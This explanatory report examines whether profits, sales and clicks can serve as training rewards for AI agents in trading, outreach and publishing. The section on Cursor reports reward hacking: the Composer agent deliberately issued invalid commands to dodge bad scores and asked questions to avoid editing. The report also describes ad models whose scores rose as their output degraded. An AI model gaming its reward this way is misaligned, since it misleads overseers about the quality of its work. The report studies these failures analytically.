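# Autonomous agents in trading, customer outreach and publishing: why real-world results are hard to use as optimisation targets

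## What these agents do, and what learning from results requires

An AI agent is a program, today usually built around a large language model, that pursues a task by taking actions such as looking up data, placing an order, sending a message or editing a web page. After each action, it observes the result and acts again. In 2025 and 2026, companies began to offer agents for work whose success can be judged only by what happens in the outside world. A trading agent buys and sells securities. An outreach agent finds possible customers and writes to them. A publishing agent writes articles or posts, puts them online and may also choose when they appear. In each case, somebody cares about an outcome, meaning what finally happens in the world after the agent acts, such as a profit, a customer who stays or a reader who has learned something.

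Developers have made language models much better at programming and mathematics by rewarding them for correct results, which a computer can check. The obvious next step is to reward the trading agent for profits and the outreach agent for sales. Whether this works depends on the kind of result being rewarded, and profits and sales differ greatly from passed tests in several ways.

### Three agents at work

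Robinhood, a US brokerage for ordinary investors, opened its platform to customers' own agents in May 2026. Four months later, Roberts (2026) reported in *Robinhood just rolled out trading agents to millions* that all of its roughly 29 million customers were getting access to agents that run on models from OpenAI and Anthropic. Customers give the agents instructions in plain English. They can place a simple order, such as $200 of Ford stock, or set up what Robinhood calls a Loop, in which the agent checks the market every morning and trades when certain conditions hold, or looks for opportunities overnight.

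The customer puts money into a separate account for the agent and can cap how much it trades at a time. The agent trades without approval unless the customer turns on confirmation for every transaction. In its launch statement for the May version, Robinhood (2026) told customers that agents might place orders without their direct input on each one, that they would be notified after every trade, and that they could disconnect the agent with one tap. But it also warned that such strategies may be "difficult to monitor or stop in real time".

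It is unclear how much trading this amounts to. Over 150,000 customers had opened agent accounts by late September, and Roberts wrote that agents were transacting on the platform nearly 30 million times a day. *Would You Let an AI Agent Trade Crypto for You?* (finanzen.at, 2026) gives the same figure for uses of Robinhood's tools, not transactions. The second reading is more plausible, since 30 million transactions a day would be about 200 per account, and The Information reported that some customers appear to use their agents mainly for research. Still, Neil McDonald, who runs the US business of the trading platform Moomoo, estimated that agents could execute some 20% of its volume by the end of the year, according to a Wall Street Journal story in the Hindustan Times, *The AI shift turning everyday investors into mini quant funds*.

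The best-documented case in outreach is Salesforce, which makes software for managing customers and uses an agent on its own sales leads. These are people who have shown some interest, for instance by filling in a form on the website. Salesforce's *100 Million Missed Opportunities Later, We Found a Better Way To Sell* describes the process. Once the company assigns a lead to the agent, the agent automatically sends a first email based on the company's records about that person, and follows up if they don't answer. When someone replies, the agent gauges their interest, sends a link for booking a meeting and copies in a human salesperson. Between July and 1 October, apparently in 2025, the agent sent 156,000 emails.

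That agent worked through names it had received, but Salesforce has since added one that looks for them. In Salesforce's *Agentforce Sales*, an announcement from about March 2026, the seller describes an ideal customer and a prospecting agent finds and ranks people who fit. The seller can then pass them to a second agent that writes to them. HubSpot, a competitor, offers an agent that does the whole sequence, from detecting promising companies to composing the message. Salesforce promises its sellers final approval over every action, but it also plans for a salesperson who used to oversee 500 leads a month to oversee 15,000. That is about 700 leads every working day, too many for anyone to read the correspondence with care, so "final approval" presumably means the power to step in.

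In March 2026, WordPress.com, a large website host, began letting AI assistants such as Claude and ChatGPT draft and publish posts, build pages, and approve and answer comments, according to The Next Web's *WordPress.com lets AI agents write, publish, and manage your site* (2026). At launch, the agent had to describe each change and ask for confirmation, and new posts began as drafts. The controls now seem looser, since the site owner can choose whether the agent asks before every change or goes ahead on its own, according to Anthropic's *WordPress*, the directory entry for connecting Claude to the service. Some newsrooms are more cautious. In a trial at the news publisher Mediahuis, reported by Press Gazette, a chain of agents writes, edits and fact-checks routine news and runs legal checks on it, and a human then reviews and publishes the story.

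### How an agent learns from a reward

The less a person checks beforehand, the more depends on what the agent has learned to do. People still do much of the teaching by hand. The Salesforce team found that its first prompts (the written instructions to the model) produced emails too generic to be useful, so it rewrote the prompts with product details. It still compares versions by A/B test, sending different versions to different people to see which does better. These methods leave the underlying model unchanged, unlike reinforcement learning, which alters it.

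The method is a loop that repeats thousands of times. The model acts according to its policy, its learned way of choosing actions, which one can picture as a probability for every possible next step in every situation. A program, a person or another model then scores the behaviour with a number, called the reward. An algorithm adjusts the model so that steps that led to high rewards become more probable and steps that led to low rewards become less probable. The method is attractive because nobody has to explain to the agent what it did right, but this also means that training cannot teach the agent anything the reward doesn't measure.

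A small calculation shows how this goes. In one common version, the agent attempts the same task several times and the algorithm compares the attempts with one another. Suppose a coding agent makes eight attempts at repairing a bug, and three of them pass the tests. With a reward of 1 for a pass and 0 for a failure, the average is 3/8, or 0.375. Each successful attempt then lies 0.625 above the average and each failed one 0.375 below it, and these differences set the size and direction of the adjustment:

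change in the policy ∝ (reward − average reward) × (the direction that makes this attempt more probable)

The adjustment applies to every step of an attempt, so if one of the three successful attempts included a pointless detour, the detour becomes more probable too. Over many attempts these errors cancel out, because pointless detours appear in failures about as often as in successes. Reinforcement learning can therefore handle occasional misleading rewards if it has enough attempts to average over.

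The optimisation target is the number that training increases. It can be the outcome itself or a proxy, which is a measure that developers use instead because it is available sooner, cheaper to collect or less noisy. Strictly speaking, even passing software tests is a proxy for whether the software works.

### One bug, one trade, one email, one article

Fixing the bug suits the method well. The tests finish within minutes, and the developer can restore the original files and let the agent try again, thousands of times if needed. Because every attempt starts from the same state, differences in the test results come almost entirely from differences in what the agent did.

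Suppose a trading agent buys $200 of Ford stock and sells it a month later for $210. The obvious reward is the $10 profit. An order this small does not move the market, so we can work out what any other purchase of that size would have earned. But nobody can rerun the month with different news. Ford's price also depends on interest rates, rivals' troubles and the market as a whole. A 5% swing in a month is not unusual for a single stock, so a foolish purchase could easily have made the same $10.

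The same doubt applies to a longer record. *AI day traders seemed like the future. Then the losses started*, a Bloomberg story in the Los Angeles Times, follows Jake Nesler, a software engineer who gave an agent $100,000 of simulated money. In its first week the agent did not chase a jump in Nvidia's shares, which avoided an estimated $10,000 loss, but it then lost money on a string of speculative trades. After some tuning it gained about 7% in 30 days, when the S&P 500 index of large US companies gained roughly 4.5%, though the account fell by as much as 22% during that time. Nesler did not claim that this showed skill, and said anybody could do it "with dumb luck on options". If a developer used the 7% gain as a single reward for the month, training would reinforce the good and bad decisions alike, and the reward would not reflect the 22% fall.

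The sales email has a longer road. Somebody fills in a form, and the agent writes within minutes. The person may open the email, may reply, may accept a meeting. At that point a human salesperson takes over, and weeks or months later there is a contract or there is not. A year after that the customer renews or leaves. Salesforce's figures show how the numbers thin out along the way:

| Stage | Count, July to 1 October | Per 1,000 emails |
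|---|---|---|
| Emails sent | 156,000 | 1,000 |
| Opened | 94,000 | 603 |
| Replied to | 2,400 | 15 |
| Meetings booked | 800 | 5 |
| Deals closed | "dozens" | fewer than 1 |

If "dozens" means 24 to 99, the agent sent between about 1,600 and 6,500 emails for each deal. An agent rewarded only for closed deals would score zero for nearly everything it wrote, good or bad. Some of the zeros would also be wrong, since a person who had not bought by 1 October may have bought in December. Some of the sales may have happened without the email, because people who ask a company for information sometimes buy without any prompting. Salesforce now measures "real business outcomes" such as meetings booked and opportunities created, and counts this as progress. These are better measures than the number of emails sent, but they are still proxies in the sense used here, because a person who books a meeting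 has not yet bought anything.

Articles pose a different difficulty. Suppose a publishing agent posts an explanation of a new local tax rule. The site counts visits within hours, and comments and shares within days. Whether readers understood the rule or filled in the form correctly becomes clear only months later, and the publisher never finds out. The responses a publisher can measure can also be misleading. The Mediahuis plan includes an agent that monitors the discussion around a story and sends an editor the outline of an opinion piece when opinion becomes polarised. This seems harmless enough as a tip to an editor, but using polarisation as a reward would train the writing agent to divide its readers.

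### Four requirements

A result must meet four conditions to serve as an optimisation target. First, it must be distinguishable from chance. A better policy has to earn measurably better rewards within the number of attempts the developer can run, and halving its advantage means about four times as many results are needed to detect it. Second, the developer must be able to tell how much of the result the agent caused (attribution), as opposed to a rising market, a gifted salesperson or a buyer who had already decided. Third, the result must arrive early enough to allow many rounds of learning, and before the market, the customers or the product have changed so much that the lesson is out of date. Fourth, it must reflect everything the owner cares about, because training does nothing to protect what the measure leaves out.

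| | Stands out from chance | Can be credited to the agent | Arrives in time | Contains what matters |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Trading (profit) | Poorly; market swings swamp most single trades | Largely, after subtracting what the whole market did | In seconds or in months, depending on the strategy | Mostly, if risk counts as well as profit |
| Outreach (sale) | Only over many thousands of emails | Doubtful; some buyers would have come anyway, and a human closes the deal | Often not; replies take days, sales can take months | In part; a sale is not yet a lasting customer |
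| Publishing (visits) | Yes, on a busy site | In part; the topic and the platforms that send readers also count | Yes, within hours | Hardly; a visit does not show that the reader learned anything |

The entries are rough and apply only to the measure named in each row. Changing the measure to fix one weakness tends to create another. Measuring outreach by replies instead of sales improves its entries for chance and time but worsens the one for content. Measuring publishing by a test of what readers understood, instead of by visits, improves content but worsens speed and cost.

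Developers find the content requirement the easiest to accept without checking, and Goodhart's law is the standard reason to check it. The economist Charles Goodhart observed in 1975, writing about British monetary policy, that a statistical regularity tends to break down once an authority relies on it for control. The usual short form is that a measure stops being a good measure when it becomes a target. Suppose that in past records the emails that led to meetings also tended to lead to sales. That link reflects how salespeople wrote when nobody was training an agent to maximise meetings. If an agent is rewarded for meetings, training will favour whatever produces them, including vague promises to people who will never buy. Meetings then increase but sales do not, so the link breaks down. This requires no ill will from the agent and no fault in the algorithm, which has maximised the reward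 it was given. The Decoder's *Robinhood lets AI agents trade shares and make credit card purchases* describes how FINRA, which oversees US brokers, warned in its 2026 report that poorly tuned reward functions could push agents towards decisions that hurt investors or markets.

People who accept all of this still disagree about what to train on. Some would use the real result, despite its noise and delay, because it is what the owner wants and enough data should average out the luck. Others prefer an early proxy, such as clicks or replies, if it has closely tracked the outcome in past data. A third group would have a judge score each decision on what the agent could have known when it acted, regardless of the result. A fourth would train the agent in a simulated market or business, where a developer can run the same month a thousand times.

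## The case for training on real results

*Welcome to the Era of Experience* (Silver and Sutton, 2025) makes the best-known argument for rewarding agents based on outcomes. David Silver led the work on the Go program AlphaGo, and Richard Sutton co-wrote the standard textbook on reinforcement learning. The paper distinguishes human prejudgement, in which a person judges an agent's action before it has had any effect, from grounded rewards, which come from the environment afterwards. Its list of possible grounded rewards includes profit, sales, visits and likes, so it covers trading, outreach and publishing.

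### The limits of a judge

If a person decides which actions earn a reward, training makes the agent do more of what that person approves of. Suppose a sales manager who scores draft emails believes that a serious email needs three paragraphs. The agent tries two blunt sentences that would have got twice as many replies, but the manager gives the draft a low score, and training makes such drafts rarer. More scoring doesn't help, because the scores are wrong. Silver and Sutton call this an "impenetrable ceiling" on performance. If the reward were based on replies, the agent could learn to write the shorter email whatever the manager believed.

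Silver and Sutton draw their evidence from games and mathematics. AlphaZero learned chess and Go by playing against itself and found strategies that changed how people play. AlphaProof started from about 100,000 formal proofs, generated a hundred million more by trial and error with a proof checker, and reached medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad. In both cases, a computer can determine immediately and without error whether the game is won or the proof is valid. The examples show that an agent with such a reward can go beyond what people have taught it. They are much weaker evidence that a month's profit would work as well as a reward, and Silver and Sutton concede that the game-playing agents never progressed to open-ended problems with ill-defined rewards.

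Silver and Sutton also respond to the worry that profit or visits leave too much out. The reward can combine several signals according to what the user wants, and the user's satisfaction can then correct the combination over time. For someone who wants to get fitter, the reward might depend on heart rate, sleep and steps. This brings human opinion back in, but it comes from a person who has experienced the results, like someone who has tasted a cake rather than an expert who has only read the recipe. Silver and Sutton do not claim that this guarantees the right reward. They also accept that real-world trials take time, which they count as a possible safety benefit because it slows AI's self-improvement, though for the developer of a sales agent the delay is mostly a drawback.

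### Why luck need not spoil the lesson

Anybody who wants to train on profits also needs an answer to luck, and the mathematics of reinforcement learning supplies a good one. Write π(a) for the probability that the policy gives to action a. A policy-gradient method, the family to which the loop of repeated attempts belongs, changes the policy after each action by

update = R × ∇ log π(a)

where R is the reward and ∇ log π(a) is the direction that makes the action more probable. Now split the reward into the part the action earned on average, r(a), and luck, ε. If the luck is independent of the action, the average update is

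E[r(a) × ∇ log π(a)] + E[ε] × E[∇ log π(a)]

The last factor is always zero. Probabilities add up to one, so making some actions more probable makes others less probable, and the changes cancel when each action is weighted by how often the policy chooses it. The second term therefore disappears, and luck does not affect the average update.

A small example shows both the strength of this result and its price. An agent chooses between trades A and B with equal probability. A earns $2 on average and B earns $1, but luck adds or subtracts $20. For a simple policy at fifty-fifty, the direction is +½ for A and −½ for B, so a positive update makes A more probable:

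| Trade | Luck | Profit | Update |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | Good | $22 | +11 |
| A | Bad | −$18 | −9 |
| B | Good | $21 | −10.5 |
| B | Bad | −$19 | +9.5 |

The four cases are equally likely, and the average update is +0.25, exactly what it would be without luck. But half of the updates favour the worse trade, and a typical one is some 40 times as large as the average. Averaging over n trades reduces the random part in proportion to the square root of n. For the average to stand two standard deviations clear of zero, the agent needs about 6,400 trades. In general, for two actions tried equally often,

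n ≈ 16 × (variance of the luck) ÷ (difference between the actions)²

If A were only 50 cents better than B, the agent would need about 25,600 trades. Many real strategies have a higher ratio of luck to skill than this.

The argument also depends on two conditions. First, the additional results must involve separate pieces of luck. Eight attempts at repairing a bug are eight tests of the agent's work, whereas eight forecasts of one election all depend on the same result. Second, the average luck must be the same whichever action the agent takes. This is roughly true when the agent chooses between purchases of equal size in similar shares, but not when it chooses between buying shares and keeping cash, because a rising market helps only the buyer. An agent that trains through two good years will learn to buy more, and adding more trades from those years will not show whether that was wise.

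### Cursor's live users

Cursor is a code editor with AI models built in, and the company has trained two of them on what its users do. One, called Tab, suggests the programmer's next edit, which the programmer can accept with a single key. Jain (2025), in *Improving Cursor Tab with online RL*, explains the reward with simplified numbers. An accepted suggestion earns 0.75, a rejected one earns −0.25, and showing nothing earns 0. If the chance of acceptance is p, showing the suggestion earns on average

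0.75p − 0.25(1 − p) = p − 0.25

which is positive only when p is above 25%. The model can thus learn when to show nothing, although nobody ever tells it the chance of acceptance.

Cursor releases a version of its model, collects users' responses to its suggestions and computes the next update. Each round takes one and a half to two hours. The speed matters because the formula for the average update holds only for suggestions made by the current version, and after an update, the responses already collected belong to an older one. The resulting model made 21% fewer suggestions, and users accepted them at a 28% higher rate. If the 28% is a relative increase, the number of accepted suggestions hardly changed (0.79 × 1.28 ≈ 1.01), so nearly all of the gain came from interrupting users less often with suggestions they would not have accepted.

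In March 2026, Jackson, Trapani and colleagues described a similar method in *Improving Composer through real-time RL*. Composer is Cursor's coding agent, which reads files, runs commands and makes edits over many steps. Such agents are usually trained in simulated coding environments, which reproduce the computer well, but the person giving the instructions is much harder to simulate. Training on real sessions avoids this problem. Each cycle takes about five hours and uses billions of tokens (fragments of text) from those sessions, and the company runs its own tests on each new version before releasing it. In A/B comparisons, the agent's edits stayed in the code 2.28% more often, dissatisfied follow-up messages fell by 3.13% and waiting time fell by 10.3%. Jackson and colleagues report that the objective is noisy and needs large batches of data before progress shows.

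Composer also learned to gain reward without doing better work. Cursor had been discarding examples in which the agent issued an invalid command, so Composer began to issue invalid commands deliberately on tasks it was likely to fail, which let it avoid a bad score. Cursor fixed this by counting invalid commands as failures. Another part of the reward depended on the edits the agent made, and the agent was not penalised for code it didn't write. Composer started asking clarifying questions instead of making risky edits, and the share of sessions with edits fell until staff noticed and changed the reward.

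Jackson and colleagues draw an optimistic lesson from this. A model that cheats on a benchmark just gets a higher score, but real users complain, so each trick works as a bug report. This is partly right, but a user who gets a polite question has little to complain about, and monitoring the edit rate, not complaints, exposed the second trick. They also write that a higher reward means a better model if the reward captures what users want, but it is doubtful whether it does.

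Acceptance is itself an early measure. GitHub's *The road to better completions* reports that the company originally optimised its rival assistant, Copilot, for acceptance, then found that this could favour many short, simple suggestions. GitHub now also counts how much of the accepted text programmers keep. Cursor has shown that a developer can train on noisy responses from real people when those responses are very numerous and arrive quickly. Tab handles over 400 million requests a day. At that rate, it handles as many requests in 34 seconds as the Salesforce agent sent emails in three months.

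### Questions the world has already answered

Forecasting lets developers use real outcomes without waiting for them. A language model doesn't know about events that happened after its training data ends, so a developer can ask it to predict the result of last month's election, show it only news from before the vote, and score the answer immediately.

Turtel, Franklin and colleagues (2025), in *Outcome-based Reinforcement Learning to Predict the Future*, did this with a fairly small model and 10,000 yes-or-no questions from Polymarket, a site where people bet on events. For each question they picked a random date before it closed and gave the model headlines from before that date. The reward was −(p − y)², where p is the probability the model stated and y is 1 if the event happened and 0 if it didn't. The squared error is called the Brier score. If the event's true probability is q, the average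 reward is

−(p − q)² − q(1 − q)

The second term measures the world's unpredictability, and it is the same whatever the forecast. The first term is best when p equals q. An overconfident forecast may score better than an honest one on a single question, but it scores worse on average.

On 1,265 later questions, the best trained version scored 0.190, where lower is better. It had also trained on 100,000 machine-generated questions, and its score came from combining seven answers. The untrained model scored 0.215, and OpenAI's o1, a much larger model, scored 0.202. Polymarket's own prices scored 0.151, much better than any of the models. A model can still profit from a market that is more accurate overall if it is right where the market is wrong. In a simulation with one share on every question, the trained model made $52 on an outlay of $433, compared with $39 for o1. Almost all of the profit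 came from questions that the market put between 40% and 60%. But the trades were hypothetical, priced at the last quote plus a cent for costs, so they do not show that anyone could have made this profit in practice.

Turtel and colleagues used each question only once, in chronological order. When a model saw the same questions again, it learned the answers instead of how to forecast. This matters because outcomes are noisy, and repeating a question provides no new outcome to help average out the luck. *LLM-based Agents for Forecasting and Prediction* (Xu et al., 2026) warns of a related problem, that rewarding a model for one realised outcome can teach it to reason towards whatever happened.

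A detail of GRPO, a popular training algorithm, caused more trouble. GRPO subtracts the average reward of a group of attempts from each reward, as in the bug-repair example, and normally then divides by the standard deviation of the group's rewards. The subtraction is harmless, because it changes the size of the average update but not its direction. *AlphaBet* (Ye, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) proves that, for forecasts from the same evidence, it multiplies the average update by 1 − 1/G for a group of G attempts, or 7/8 for eight attempts. The trouble comes from the division. Suppose an event has a true probability of 10% and the model's forecasts scatter closely around 10%. The scores differ about nine times as much if the event happens as they do if it doesn't. Dividing by that spread therefore makes updates when the event happens about nine times smaller, relative to updates when it doesn't.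 By the paper's formula, training then pushes the model towards a forecast of roughly 1.2%, and the distortion gets worse as the forecasts fall.

In Turtel and colleagues' results, 39.3% of forecasts made with the division were below 10% or above 90%, and many were exactly 0 or 1. Without it, the share was 7.9%, although that model sometimes switched to Chinese or produced gibberish and needed other safeguards. In a separate controlled comparison, Ye and colleagues found that the division made the probabilities worse, while the model picked the right answer about as often as before. Outcome training can therefore fail even where the noise argument is sound, because a routine step in the algorithm breaks the conditions that argument depends on.

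Researchers have also looked for ways to learn more from each outcome. A model that reasons badly still has a 50% chance of being right on an evenly balanced yes-or-no question, so the reward often reinforces bad reasoning. Chandak, Goel and colleagues (2025), in *Scaling Open-Ended Reasoning to Predict the Future*, therefore used questions with open answers, such as who would become Ukraine's next prime minister, which are hard to get right by luck. A program wrote the questions from about 248,000 news articles, and about 52,000 questions passed the filters. Many drafts gave away the answer in their wording, and a model trained on unrepaired questions became worse at forecasting. An 8-billion-parameter model trained on the repaired questions matched much larger commercial models. Xu et al. point out that nobody has tested the model with real money.

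Ye and colleagues trained an agent to search dated news and forecast the same event on several dates, so 1,028 events yielded 3,965 forecasts. On a version of the Brier score that runs from 0 to 2, the agent improved from 0.731 to 0.626, while training on one date per event reached only 0.668. The gain was largest for forecasts made more than two weeks ahead. Forecasts of the same event are all scored against one outcome, which depends partly on chance, so they provide less information than the same number of forecasts of separate events. The trained agent, like Turtel and colleagues' model, remained less accurate than the betting market.

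### When history can supply the outcome

Training on resolved questions works because the forecast does not affect the outcome. For example, Ukraine's parliament would have chosen the same prime minister whatever the model had predicted. Once the outcome is recorded, the developer can compute the reward for every possible forecast, including ones nobody made.

A small trade, such as the $200 of Ford stock, has nearly the same property. The developer can use the price record to calculate the profit from buying, selling or doing nothing, but has to make assumptions about trading costs. The method does not work for orders large enough to move the price.

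For agents built on language models, past events can also stand in for future ones only if the model hasn't read about them. Ye and colleagues used a model released in July 2025 and seven months of events, from August 2025 to February 2026. A trading agent needs experience of booms, crashes and dull years, but the model has probably read about most of those. The usable period starts later with each newer model, so Chandak and colleagues treat their method of generating questions as more durable than any fixed set of questions. *FutureWorld* (2026) describes an alternative, training on questions that are still open and waiting for the answers, in an experiment that ran for eight consecutive days. This is practical when questions resolve within days, but much less so when they take a year.

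Outreach records lack the necessary data on how customers would have responded to a different approach. A company knows that a customer ignored the email it sent in March, but not how she would have answered a shorter one, or the same one in May. *Narrow Decision Models* (2026) gives the example of a message routed to one department of an organisation, where the result shows whether that department was the right one, but not which other would have been. Similarly, a publisher has visit figures only for the articles it published, under the headlines it chose.

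Such records can also mislead. Bansal, Schilbe and Barnes (2026), in *Measuring and Teaching Language Model Agents to Act on Delayed Consequences*, give the example of a shop with an empty shelf. Its sales log shows no purchases of the missing product and no record of the customers who wanted it. An agent that relied on the log alone would conclude that demand was low and order even less. Sales outreach records have the same gap, since they contain no replies from people salespeople chose not to contact.

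If a company chose at random between a few standard emails and recorded the probability of sending each one, it can reweight the old replies to estimate how a different mix would have done. This doesn't work for an agent that writes every email from scratch, because the records almost never contain its exact text. A developer could instead use the old emails to train a model that predicts replies and use it to score the new ones, but the agent would then be learning from predictions instead of real results.

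To learn from real results, an outreach agent has to write to real people, much as Cursor has to show its suggestions to real programmers. The Salesforce agent booked about five meetings per 1,000 emails. Detecting a new style that books six per 1,000 would take roughly 88,000 emails, according to the formula for comparing two actions. At the agent's pace, that single comparison would take more than seven weeks.

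## The case for training on early measures such as clicks

Replies come sooner than meetings and are more common. If a new style of email raised the Salesforce agent's replies by a fifth, from 15 to 18 per 1,000, the company could detect the change with about 29,000 emails, or two and a half weeks of sending. Detecting the same percentage improvement in meetings would take 88,000 emails. For rare events, if one is ten times as common as another, detecting a given percentage improvement in it takes about a tenth of the data.

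Aampe, a company whose agents send marketing messages, argues from this that an agent should not learn from the outcome. Businesses are right to care whether customers stay, but an agent cannot observe that for months. It can observe whether a customer became more active shortly after a message than she would otherwise have been. A sales manager can similarly judge a conversation by whether the prospect joins the next call and brings colleagues, without expecting a signature that day. Aampe also claims in its blog post that these small signs of activity eventually lead customers to stay, but it offers no data to support this. The best evidence that early measures can be used to train a model comes from advertising.

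### Meta's ad-writing model

Advertisers on Facebook can write the text of an ad and ask a language model for variations. They can use, edit or ignore the suggestions, and run up to five texts for one ad. Meta launched the feature in November 2023 with a model trained to imitate curated examples. In *Improving Generative Ad Text on Facebook using Reinforcement Learning*, Jiang, Nikulkov and colleagues (2025) describe training a model called AdLlama to raise the click-through rate, which is the number of clicks divided by the number of times Facebook shows the ad. They started from the 7-billion-parameter version of Llama 2 Chat, a small model from 2023.

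According to a footnote in the paper, the real goal is conversions, usually purchases. But purchases are so rare that their rate is far noisier than the click-through rate, so the team settled for clicks. Purchases also tend to come later than clicks, so recent records would show some future buyers as failures.

An ad's click-through rate depends on the picture, the audience and the product as well as the wording, so on its own it is a poor measure of the wording. But many advertisers had already been testing several handwritten texts in the same ad, with everything else unchanged. The team collected English texts from these tests that had at least 2,000 views each, formed about 7 million pairs, and marked the text with the higher click-through rate in each pair as the better one. This removes most of the attribution problem, but perhaps not all of it. Facebook's delivery system favours texts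 that do well, so the two texts in a pair may not have reached the same kind of viewer.

From these pairs the team trained a reward model, a separate model that gives every text a score r. The probability that text 1 beats text 2 depends on the difference between their scores:

P(1 beats 2) = 1 ÷ (1 + e^−(r₁ − r₂))

Two items with equal scores each have a predicted 50% chance of winning, and a lead of 0.28 raises the higher-scoring item's chance to 57%. Training adjusts the scores to make the recorded winners as probable as possible. On pairs not used in training, the reward model picked the winner about 57% of the time.

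A reward model that is right 57% of the time is not much better than a coin toss, but some of its apparent errors come from wrong labels. Suppose one text truly earns clicks from 3.3% of viewers and the other from 3%. With 2,000 views each, the worse text gets more clicks about 29% of the time by chance. Labels based on purchases would be much less reliable. If 5% of clickers buy, each text has about three purchases, and the winner is nearly random. The model can still be useful because training averages over many texts, but its mistakes must not all favour the same kind of text.

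The team then had the language model write variations, scored them with the reward model and trained it to maximise the average of

r(x, y) − β × KL(π ‖ π_ref) − α × length(y)

where x is the advertiser's text and y the variation. KL, the Kullback–Leibler divergence, measures how far the policy π has drifted from the model before this training, π_ref. The weight β sets the price of drifting. The last term charges for length, because the model otherwise tended to write longer and longer ads.

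These penalties did not fully solve the problem. After a certain number of training steps, the ads became repetitive or irrelevant even as the score kept rising. The team chose an earlier version of the model, using a small number of human comparisons and a second reward model trained on different data. AdLlama's reward was a prediction of clicks based on ads that people had written, rather than actual clicks on its own ads, and clicks are themselves only a proxy for what advertisers want.

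### The test on 34,849 advertisers

From 16 February to 25 April 2024, Meta randomly gave 34,849 US advertisers either AdLlama or a model built on the same base but trained only to imitate good ads. The advertisers created about 640,000 ad variations. Those with AdLlama had a 6.7% higher click-through rate (p = 0.0296), roughly 3.3% instead of 3.1%. The standard error reported by Jiang and colleagues implies a 95% range of about 0.6% to 13% for the increase, so the test shows an improvement but leaves its size uncertain. The number of views did not change detectably, so the improvement came from additional clicks.

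Advertisers with AdLlama also created 18.5% more variations, about 19.9 each compared with 16.8, but not more ads. Jiang and colleagues take this as a sign that advertisers liked the suggestions better. The increase also makes the main result harder to interpret, because Facebook's delivery system had more texts to choose from, and some of the additional clicks may be due to that wider choice rather than better writing.

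The paper calls the result a substantial improvement in advertisers' return on investment. But its analysis covers clicks, views, and the number of ads and variations, while an advertiser's return also depends on what people do after they click.

Other companies have since trained on clicks. In *CTR-Driven Ad Text Generation via Online Feedback Preference Optimization* (Chen, Ren and colleagues, 2025), a team at Alibaba describes a model that writes product titles for a large shopping platform. The first version was trained on 50,000 pairs of titles from live tests, and its titles beat human-written ones only 42.1% of the time. Part of the problem was that some products had few views. A model trained on pairs with at most 100 views ordered new pairs correctly 52.3% of the time, compared with 57.6% for one trained on pairs with more than 500 views.

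To address this, the team ran every test twice with identical settings. It gave a pair of titles full weight in training if the same title won both times, and half weight otherwise. It also gave more weight to larger gains in clicks. Since late 2024, the resulting system has raised clicks by 1.11% and revenue per thousand views by 1.02% over human-written titles. If advertisers pay the platform by the click, the revenue gain doesn't confirm that the extra clicks were worth something to them, because the platform's revenue would rise with clicks whether or not anyone bought more.

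Meta's use of the method was still the subject of a talk at a software developers' conference in November 2025 (QCon San Francisco, 2025), though the abstract does not name the model then in use. According to the marketing agency Common Thread Collective, Mark Zuckerberg said in 2026 that 9 million small businesses were using at least one of Meta's AI creative tools. That figure includes tools for pictures as well as text.

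### More clicks, fewer sales

Suppose a shop tests two texts for the same ad, showing each to 100,000 viewers. Text A describes the product and its price, while Text B hints at a surprising discount.

| | Text A | Text B |
|---|---|---|
| Viewers | 100,000 | 100,000 |
| Share who click | 2% | 3% |
| Clicks | 2,000 | 3,000 |
| Share of clickers who buy | 5% | 2.5% |
| Purchases | 100 | 75 |
| Purchases per viewer | 0.10% | 0.075% |

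B gets 50% more clicks than A, so an agent rewarded for clicks will learn to write like B. But B makes 25% fewer sales. If the shop pays $1 a click, each sale costs $20 with A and $40 with B.

By the formula for comparing two actions, the shop needs about 3,900 viewers to show that B gets more clicks and about 224,000 to show that A sells more. Measuring clicks is nearly 60 times as fast, but in this case it leads the shop to choose the wrong ad. Showing the ads to more people while still judging them by clicks would only make the shop more certain of that choice.

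Such a failure requires the additional clickers to be much less interested than the original ones. B would sell only as much as A if the share of its clickers who bought fell by a third, from 5% to 3.33%. When the gain in clicks is smaller, a smaller drop is enough to cancel it. AdLlama's 6.7% gain would produce no extra sales if the share of clickers who buy fell by 6.3%, for instance from 5% to just under 4.7%. The published analysis does not show that this happened, but a text that attracts additional clicks will plausibly attract some from people who are only curious.

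### Predicting the outcome from several early measures

A shop can often tell within minutes which clickers are interested in buying and which are only curious. Suppose past records show that clickers who stay on the site for more than a minute buy 10% of the time, and that the others almost never buy. If half of A's 2,000 clickers stay but only a quarter of B's 3,000 do, the predicted sales are 100 for A and 75 for B. This is the right answer, and the shop gets it without waiting for any purchases.

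Economists have a general method for this, which Athey, Chetty and colleagues (2025), in *The Surrogate Index*, developed for programmes such as job training whose effects take years to appear. It combines two sets of data. The historical records contain the early measures S and the eventual outcome Y. The experiment contains the early measures and the action each person received, but not yet the outcome. The first step is to estimate from the historical records

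μ(s, x) = E[Y | S = s, X = x]

which is the average outcome for people with early measures s and background x. This prediction is the surrogate index. The effect of a new action is then the difference in the average prediction:

effect = E[μ(S, X) | new action] − E[μ(S, X) | old action]

In the simplest, linear case, the researcher multiplies the effect on each early measure by that measure's weight in the historical records and adds up the results. These weights replace somebody's opinion of how much a click or a minute on the site is worth. To train an agent, a developer would use μ as the reward, so that the agent is rewarded for an ad's predicted sales as soon as the early measures are in.

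The method depends on three assumptions. The first is that the experiment assigns actions at random, or as good as random given what is known about each person. An A/B test does this. The second, called surrogacy, is that the action affects the outcome only through the early measures. More exactly, among people with the same S and X, knowing which action a person received does not help predict Y. This also rules out hidden causes that affect both the early measures and the outcome. The third, called comparability, is that the early measures predict the outcome in the experiment just as they did in the historical records.

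Athey and colleagues themselves use clickbait as an example of how this can fail. If the historical records come from informative ads, where clicks and purchases go together, an index based on clicks alone will overrate a clickbait ad. Adding time on the website reduces the error, and more measures generally make the surrogacy assumption more plausible. But nobody can test the assumption with these two datasets, because neither contains both the action and the outcome.

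They tested the method on a job training programme in California whose outcomes were known. They hid the long-term results from one site, Riverside, and built the index from the records of three others. Using only the first six quarters of data on employment, earnings and benefits, the index came close to the programme's effect on employment over nine years, with standard errors 35% smaller. The errors are smaller because the prediction leaves out changes in the outcome that are unrelated to the early measures, so an index can reduce noise as well as delay.

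*Targeting for long-term outcomes* (2020) comes closer to training, since it used an index to choose actions. It compared rules for deciding which customers to target, with revenue over 18 months as the outcome. After the first month, estimates based on the index were indistinguishable from those based on actual 18-month revenue. A rule that maximised revenue over the first one to six months did not detectably beat what the company was already doing. The rule based on the index gave results similar to those of a rule based on actual 18-month revenue, but the comparison had little statistical power, according to *Evaluating for the Long Term* (Sigerson, Cunningham and colleagues, 2026), a report on a workshop with 26 experts from 15 online platforms and four universities.

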